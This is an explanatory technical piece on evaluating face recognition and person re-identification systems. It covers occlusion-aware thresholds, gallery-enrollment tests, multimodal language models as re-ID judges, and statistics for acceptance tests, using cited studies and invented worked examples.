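The paper gives no refusal rate for IJB-C, so the 18.85% cannot be split into genuine pairs that the system refused and genuine pairs that it compared and rejected. At a gate, a refused traveller needs another photograph, while a rejected one may face questions about a false passport. An operator should ask for both numbers, and for refusals by demographic group. On mugshots, the system refused almost no one in any group at this cutoff, but mugshots are easy images. Deng and colleagues expect skin colour, hair, make-up and accessories to affect how recognisable a face is.

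### Using the score for video and bodies

When a system has several frames of one person, it can give weak frames less weight instead of refusing them. Deng and colleagues weight each embedding by the square of its score, so a frame that scores 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.3. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, this lowered one network's FNMR from 11.40% to 6.27%. A stronger network's FNMR fell only from 5.92% to 5.28%. Subtracting the part of each embedding that points towards the cluster, much like the earlier camera correction, lowered the first network's FNMR almost as much, to 6.44%.

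In a brief re-ID experiment on Market-1501, a cutoff of 0.70 raised mean average precision (mAP) from 72.0% to 73.1%.

Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, add two distances to the measure:

index = d_UI × d_N / d_P

d_UI is the distance from the cluster, d_N the distance to the nearest wrong person's prototype, and d_P the distance to the right person's. A clear face with distances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 has an index of 1.6, while an obscure one with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has an index of 0.25. New people have no prototypes, so a small added module learns to predict the index from the image.

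Chai and colleagues also train the network to push images with a low index away from the cluster. This may bring out details that the network had not been using, but it can't add details missing from the image. After such training, the operator should choose the cutoff again and check that the newly accepted images match the right people.

Neither measure detects whether two images share the same kind of obstruction. A sharp photograph of someone in a surgical mask may be far from the cluster and still match a stranger in a similar mask, so the operator must also handle covered images that pass the cutoff.

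### Separate thresholds for covered and uncovered pairs

Most algorithms in NIST's 2020 study made many more false matches at an unchanged threshold when both faces were masked. A separate threshold for such pairs can bring the false match rate back down. The tester sets it the same way as the ordinary threshold, but uses impostor pairs in which both people wear masks.

In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 0.40 gave an FMR of 0.1% on uncovered faces but 3% when both faces were covered. Suppose that raising the threshold to 0.55 for covered pairs brings the FMR back to 0.1% but raises the FNMR from 6% to 20%. The operator can then decide whether to accept that FNMR or have people enrol without masks. The higher threshold doesn't change the order of search results, so strangers in matching masks will still rank above the right person as often as before.

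The tester should set the threshold with the occluder that causes the most false matches. If 10% of masked impostor pairs wear matching masks and have a false match rate (FMR) of 3%, and the rest have an FMR of 0.5%, the average FMR is 0.75%. A threshold that lowers the average to 0.1% may still leave the matching pairs at about 0.4%.

The system has to detect which faces are covered to apply the right threshold. Suppose a detector finds 95% of masks and its mistakes on the two images in a pair are independent. It then flags both faces in about 90% of masked pairs, and the system applies the ordinary threshold to the other 10%. Those pairs have an FMR of 3%, which raises the overall rate for masked pairs to 0.38%, almost four times the target.

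A safer rule applies the stricter threshold if the detector flags either face. Only 0.25% of masked pairs are then judged at the looser threshold, and the FMR is 0.107%. The drawback is that people with a mask in only one image are also held to the stricter threshold, which they didn't need.

The safer rule fails if the detector makes the same mistake on both images. If it never recognises a certain patterned scarf, two strangers wearing that scarf always get the ordinary threshold, and an impostor could choose the scarf for that reason. A detector that mistakes beards for masks would apply the stricter threshold to bearded men and reject them more often. The acceptance test should use the detector's actual output, because labels added by hand would not reveal these mistakes.

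### A threshold that adapts to each image

An alternative is to adjust the threshold gradually with the amount of covering. Abdullah (2026), in *PLGSA-Transformer*, trains a small module to estimate occlusion as a number s between 0 and 1, and sets the threshold for each new image to

τ × (1 + 0.08 × s)

This threshold applies to cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher value makes the test looser. At the base value of 0.355, the test accepts similarities of at least 0.645. With s = 1, the minimum similarity would drop to 0.617. This small change limits both the harm from a wrong estimate and the benefit from a correct one.

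In practice the adjustment was even smaller, raising the threshold by 3% to 4%. The module gave all masked faces a score between 0.43 and 0.52, although it was trained on labels in which a mask counts as 1.

A looser threshold may suit pairs with one masked image, where FNMR is the main problem, but pairs with two masked images would need a stricter one. Abdullah's system accepted 834 of 858 genuine pairs and none of 858 impostor pairs. Abdullah tested masked faces only against unmasked ones, so these results don't cover pairs with two masked images.

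The search results in the same study suggest otherwise. When the system compared each masked face with a gallery of 858 people, the top result was wrong 189 times. The study tabulates six of these errors, with similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, far above the limit of about 0.63. It marks them "not matched" because the identities differ, but a system without access to the true identities would have accepted all six. The verification test used only 858 of the more than 700,000 possible pairings of a masked face with a stranger's gallery entry, and evidently did not include these.

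### Is the person in the gallery at all?

An investigator often can't know whether the person in a photograph is enrolled in the gallery being searched. If they aren't, every candidate is wrong, and a false lead may end in a wrongful arrest. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds with a rule that doesn't use one. The rule treats the person as enrolled only if ten face matchers all rank the same identity first.

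The table gives their results for a gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each. The first number in each cell is the share of enrolled people the method recognises as enrolled, and the second is the share of unenrolled people it recognises as absent. The researchers reduced the query images to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and then enlarged them again.

| Query image | Fixed threshold | Best threshold for that quality | Ten matchers agree |
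| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 93.9% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 33.0% / 100% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 84.2% / 96.7% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 0.9% / 100% | 64.4% / 65.1% | 33.0% / 98.4% |

With a fixed threshold of 0.495, chosen using clear images, the system missed almost everyone at the lowest image quality. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across the galleries and image qualities tested. An operator can't use the best threshold for each search, because finding it requires knowing who is enrolled.

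Agreement degrades more gradually, but on clear images it produces more false leads than the threshold. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches with clear images and 100 of the people are enrolled. The ten matchers would agree on all 100, but also on a wrong person in about 55 of the other 900 searches. The fixed threshold would produce about two false leads.

Pangelinan and colleagues also report that the agreed identity is correct in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 66% to 84% for the best threshold at the lowest quality. These figures cover only enrolled people, so they exclude the 55 false leads. Using more matchers produces fewer false leads but also means that more enrolled people are missed. At the lowest quality, with one photograph per person, going from two matchers to ten raised the share of absent people recognised as absent from 75.2% to 98.1% but lowered the share of enrolled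 people identified from 51.9% to 27.7%.

The test didn't include masks or other obstacles, and everyone in it was a Black man from one mugshot collection. The ten matchers had the same architecture and training images, and differed only in their starting weights. If all ten encode blue masks, they may well all pick the same stranger in a blue mask. Before treating agreement as a safeguard against shortcuts, an operator would need matchers with different training data and a test in which different people are hidden by the same kinds of obstacle.

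An earlier method from the same research group is closer to a shortcut test. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) look at where the top-ranked person's other photographs appear in the results. They suspect that a wrong top result often comes from an incidental similarity, such as a beard, an expression or the lighting, which that person's other photographs may lack. If Beth wrongly ranks first because of her sunglasses in one photograph, her other three might appear at positions 40, 900 and 2,300, whereas the other photographs of a correct match might appear at 2, 3 and 5. They train a small classifier to tell such patterns apart.

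When the person in the query wore real sunglasses, the classifier was right about 95% of the time with AdaFace, a matcher designed for low-quality images. It was right 79% to 83% of the time with ArcFace and 73% to 75% with FaceNet. Guessing would give 50%. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each image condition and demographic group, so this method also depends on recognising the condition correctly. If Beth wears the same sunglasses in all her gallery photographs, those photographs may all rank high and make the false match look genuine.

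### Asking a multimodal language model

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so an operator can ask one to compare people and ignore their clothes. Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, use Qwen3.6-27B to check the results of two specialised re-ID models. If the re-ID models rank different people first, the language model receives up to eight candidate images from each and reorders them. If they agree, the system keeps one model's ranking.

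The test used CHIRLA, a collection of footage of 22 people in an office over seven months. The better re-ID model averaged 51.4% rank-1 accuracy, and the best simple way of combining the two models' results reached 55.0%. Using the language model raised the average to 64.4%. Its gains over the better re-ID model were 11 to 14 points in the two scenarios that span different days and 12 to 15 points in the two that stay within one session. Participants changed clothes between sessions, so one would expect larger gains across days if the language model helped mainly by ignoring clothes.

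The prompt tells the model not to rely on clothing, with an exception, and lists attributes to compare. When Dominguez-Dager and colleagues removed these instructions one at a time, rank-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.7 points. None of the drops was statistically significant, including the one from removing the ban on clothing.

That doesn't show whether the ban stopped the model from using clothing. The comparison appears to use a single-session scenario, where people mostly kept the same clothes, so clothing would have helped. The earlier two-run test would be better. It puts the query's jacket on the right person in one run and on a stranger in the other. If the ban works, accuracy should differ less between the two runs with the ban than without it.

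A sentence telling the model which image was the query had a much larger effect, adding 4.8 to 8.5 points. The model also made errors with cues that the ban didn't cover. In one example, it took long hair as a sign that a person was a woman and moved the correct images down from positions 2–4 to positions 9–11.

Changing the order in which the language model saw the two lists changed its first choice in 18% to 31% of the searches it handled, depending on the scenario. An operator could run both orders and refuse to answer when the first choices differ, though the study didn't test this. Agreement between the two re-ID models isn't enough for a safe answer, because when they agreed, they chose the wrong person a quarter of the time. Since the right person was always in the gallery, the study doesn't show how often the language model would promote a stranger when the right person is absent.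 The language model returns a ranking without similarity scores, so the operator can't set a threshold for it.

Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, tested language models as recognisers by having them match a person in first-person video to reference images of six people who lived together. In one version of the test, written descriptions replaced the images. Random guessing would score 50%.

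| Model | No references | One image | All images | Descriptions of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.50% | 62.75% | 85.25% | 62.75% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.25% | 65.50% | 75.75% | 78.00% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 55.75% | 67.50% | 88.00% | 81.75% |

Additional images helped all three models, but Gemma-4-31B did slightly better with descriptions. Hair, glasses and clothes are easier to describe than the proportions of a face, so these cues may account for much of its accuracy. The scores don't measure each cue's contribution separately, and six housemates may differ enough in hair and build to make the task easy. For now, a language model might help a human reviewer rank a short list, but these studies don't support using it to confirm an identity.

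### An acceptance test before and after a fix

Suppose a hospital uses a face matcher at the staff entrance and a re-ID model in the corridors. The matcher too often matches strangers in blue masks, and the re-ID model fails to recognize people who change clothes. The supplier offers two updates. Before testing them, the hospital writes down its limits and withholds one kind of obstacle, patterned scarves, from the supplier.

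For each version, the tester sets the threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% on uncovered faces and uses the same threshold for every other condition. Accuracy is calculated for equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. The average includes pairs with no masks, one mask and two blue masks. All figures are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Before | Update A | Update B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
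| Average accuracy | None | 96.72% | 98.24% | 97.04% |
| Accuracy, uncovered faces | At least 99.5% | 99.70% | 99.75% | 99.70% |
| FMR, two blue masks | At most 0.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| FMR, one blue and one black mask | At most 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| FMR, matching sunglasses | At most 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| FMR, matching patterned scarves | At most 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
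| Rank-1, same clothes | At least 90% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Rank-1, changed clothes | At least 50% | 35% | 36% | 54% |
| Refused images, uncovered | At most 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Refused images, covered | At most 5% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

A buyer who looked only at average accuracy would choose Update A, which leaves both shortcuts in place. Its average is the best because it rejects fewer genuine pairs. The FNMR falls from 10% to 4% with one mask and from 6% to 3% with two. But strangers in blue masks match as often as before, and much more often than strangers whose masks differ in colour. The re-ID model also still fails when people change clothes.

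With Update B, mask colour no longer affects the FMR, and accuracy on people who have changed clothes rises by 19 points. But the update still matches too many strangers in scarves, the one obstacle the supplier couldn't train on. The hospital could reject the update, or accept it on condition that staff check anyone in a scarf by hand.

The tester also has to rule out that Update B improved by refusing images, since refusals that count as non-matches lower the FMR, just as processing failures do. Refusing 4% of covered images at random would lower the FMR for two blue masks only from 3% to 2.76%, so random refusals can't explain the drop to 0.1%. But Update B may refuse the images that cause false matches. To check, the tester runs the old version on only the images that Update B accepted. If the old version's FMR is still close to 3%, the improvement came from the new matching.

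Cleaner attribution maps from the supplier can't replace any row of the table, since maps can improve while behaviour stays the same.

### How many pairs and people

The rule of three from the mask tests is based on the probability of seeing no false match in N independent impostor pairs. If the true false match rate is p, this probability is (1 − p)^N. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When a test of N pairs produces no false matches, 3/N is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the false match rate.

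| Claimed FMR | Pairs needed with no false match | Pairs needed with one false match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Abdullah tested 858 impostor pairs. Even if the pairs are independent, the bound is 0.35%, which would allow up to 350 false matches in every 100,000 comparisons of strangers.

Independent impostor pairs are hard to get. The photographs of 776 people make just over 300,000 pairs, but each person appears in 775 of them, so one person whose face resembles many others can cause dozens of false matches. The tester would need 600,000 people to make 300,000 pairs in which nobody appears twice.

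Resampling by person shows how much this matters. The tester draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, until the new group is as large as the original. The tester keeps all images of a person together and leaves out comparisons between two copies of the same person. After recalculating the FMR for a thousand or more groups drawn this way, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

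Suppose the hospital tested 500 people, which gives 124,750 impostor pairs. Update B's FMR of 0.1% with blue masks then means about 125 false matches. If the pairs were independent, the upper end of the 95% range would be about 147. But suppose one nurse is involved in 60 of the false matches. Some resampled groups leave her out and have about 65 false matches, while others include her three times and have about 245. The upper end of the range is now roughly 270, or 0.22%, so the hospital can't yet be confident that the update meets its limit of 0.2%. It needs to test more people, and more photographs of the same 500 wouldn't help much.

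Dominguez-Dager and colleagues resampled by person and found a 95% range of 9.3 to 16.8 points for their average gain of 12.9. The language model's improvement is therefore unlikely to depend on one or two people in the test. But resampling can only reuse the same 22 people, so it can't show how the method would do with a different workforce.

### New obstacles and familiar people

The tester should hold back several examples of each type of obstacle for the test and vary their colour and shape, because a thousand photographs with the same patterned scarf test only one scarf. The report should give the worst result as well as the average. If possible, each person should wear several of the obstacles. Abdullah could photograph or find most people in only one type of mask, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the mask from differences between the people who wore it.

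The people in the test should also be new to the model. A model recognises people from its training collection more easily than strangers, even in new photographs. If 200 of 1,000 test subjects were in the training data and the model finds 95% of them but only 70% of the others, the overall score is 75%. At a site where everyone is new, the expected score is 70%. Overlap between the training and test subjects can also hide shortcuts, because the model may have learned a person's usual jacket along with their face.

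Dominguez-Dager and colleagues chose CHIRLA partly because nobody had trained a publicly released re-ID model on it. This gives less assurance about the language model, which was trained on a vast collection of web images. The supplier of a purchased system may be unable or unwilling to list the people in its training data. The operator can then test the system with photographs of consenting staff that were taken after training finished and never published online. Staff with many public photographs may still be in the training data, so the tester should report their results separately.
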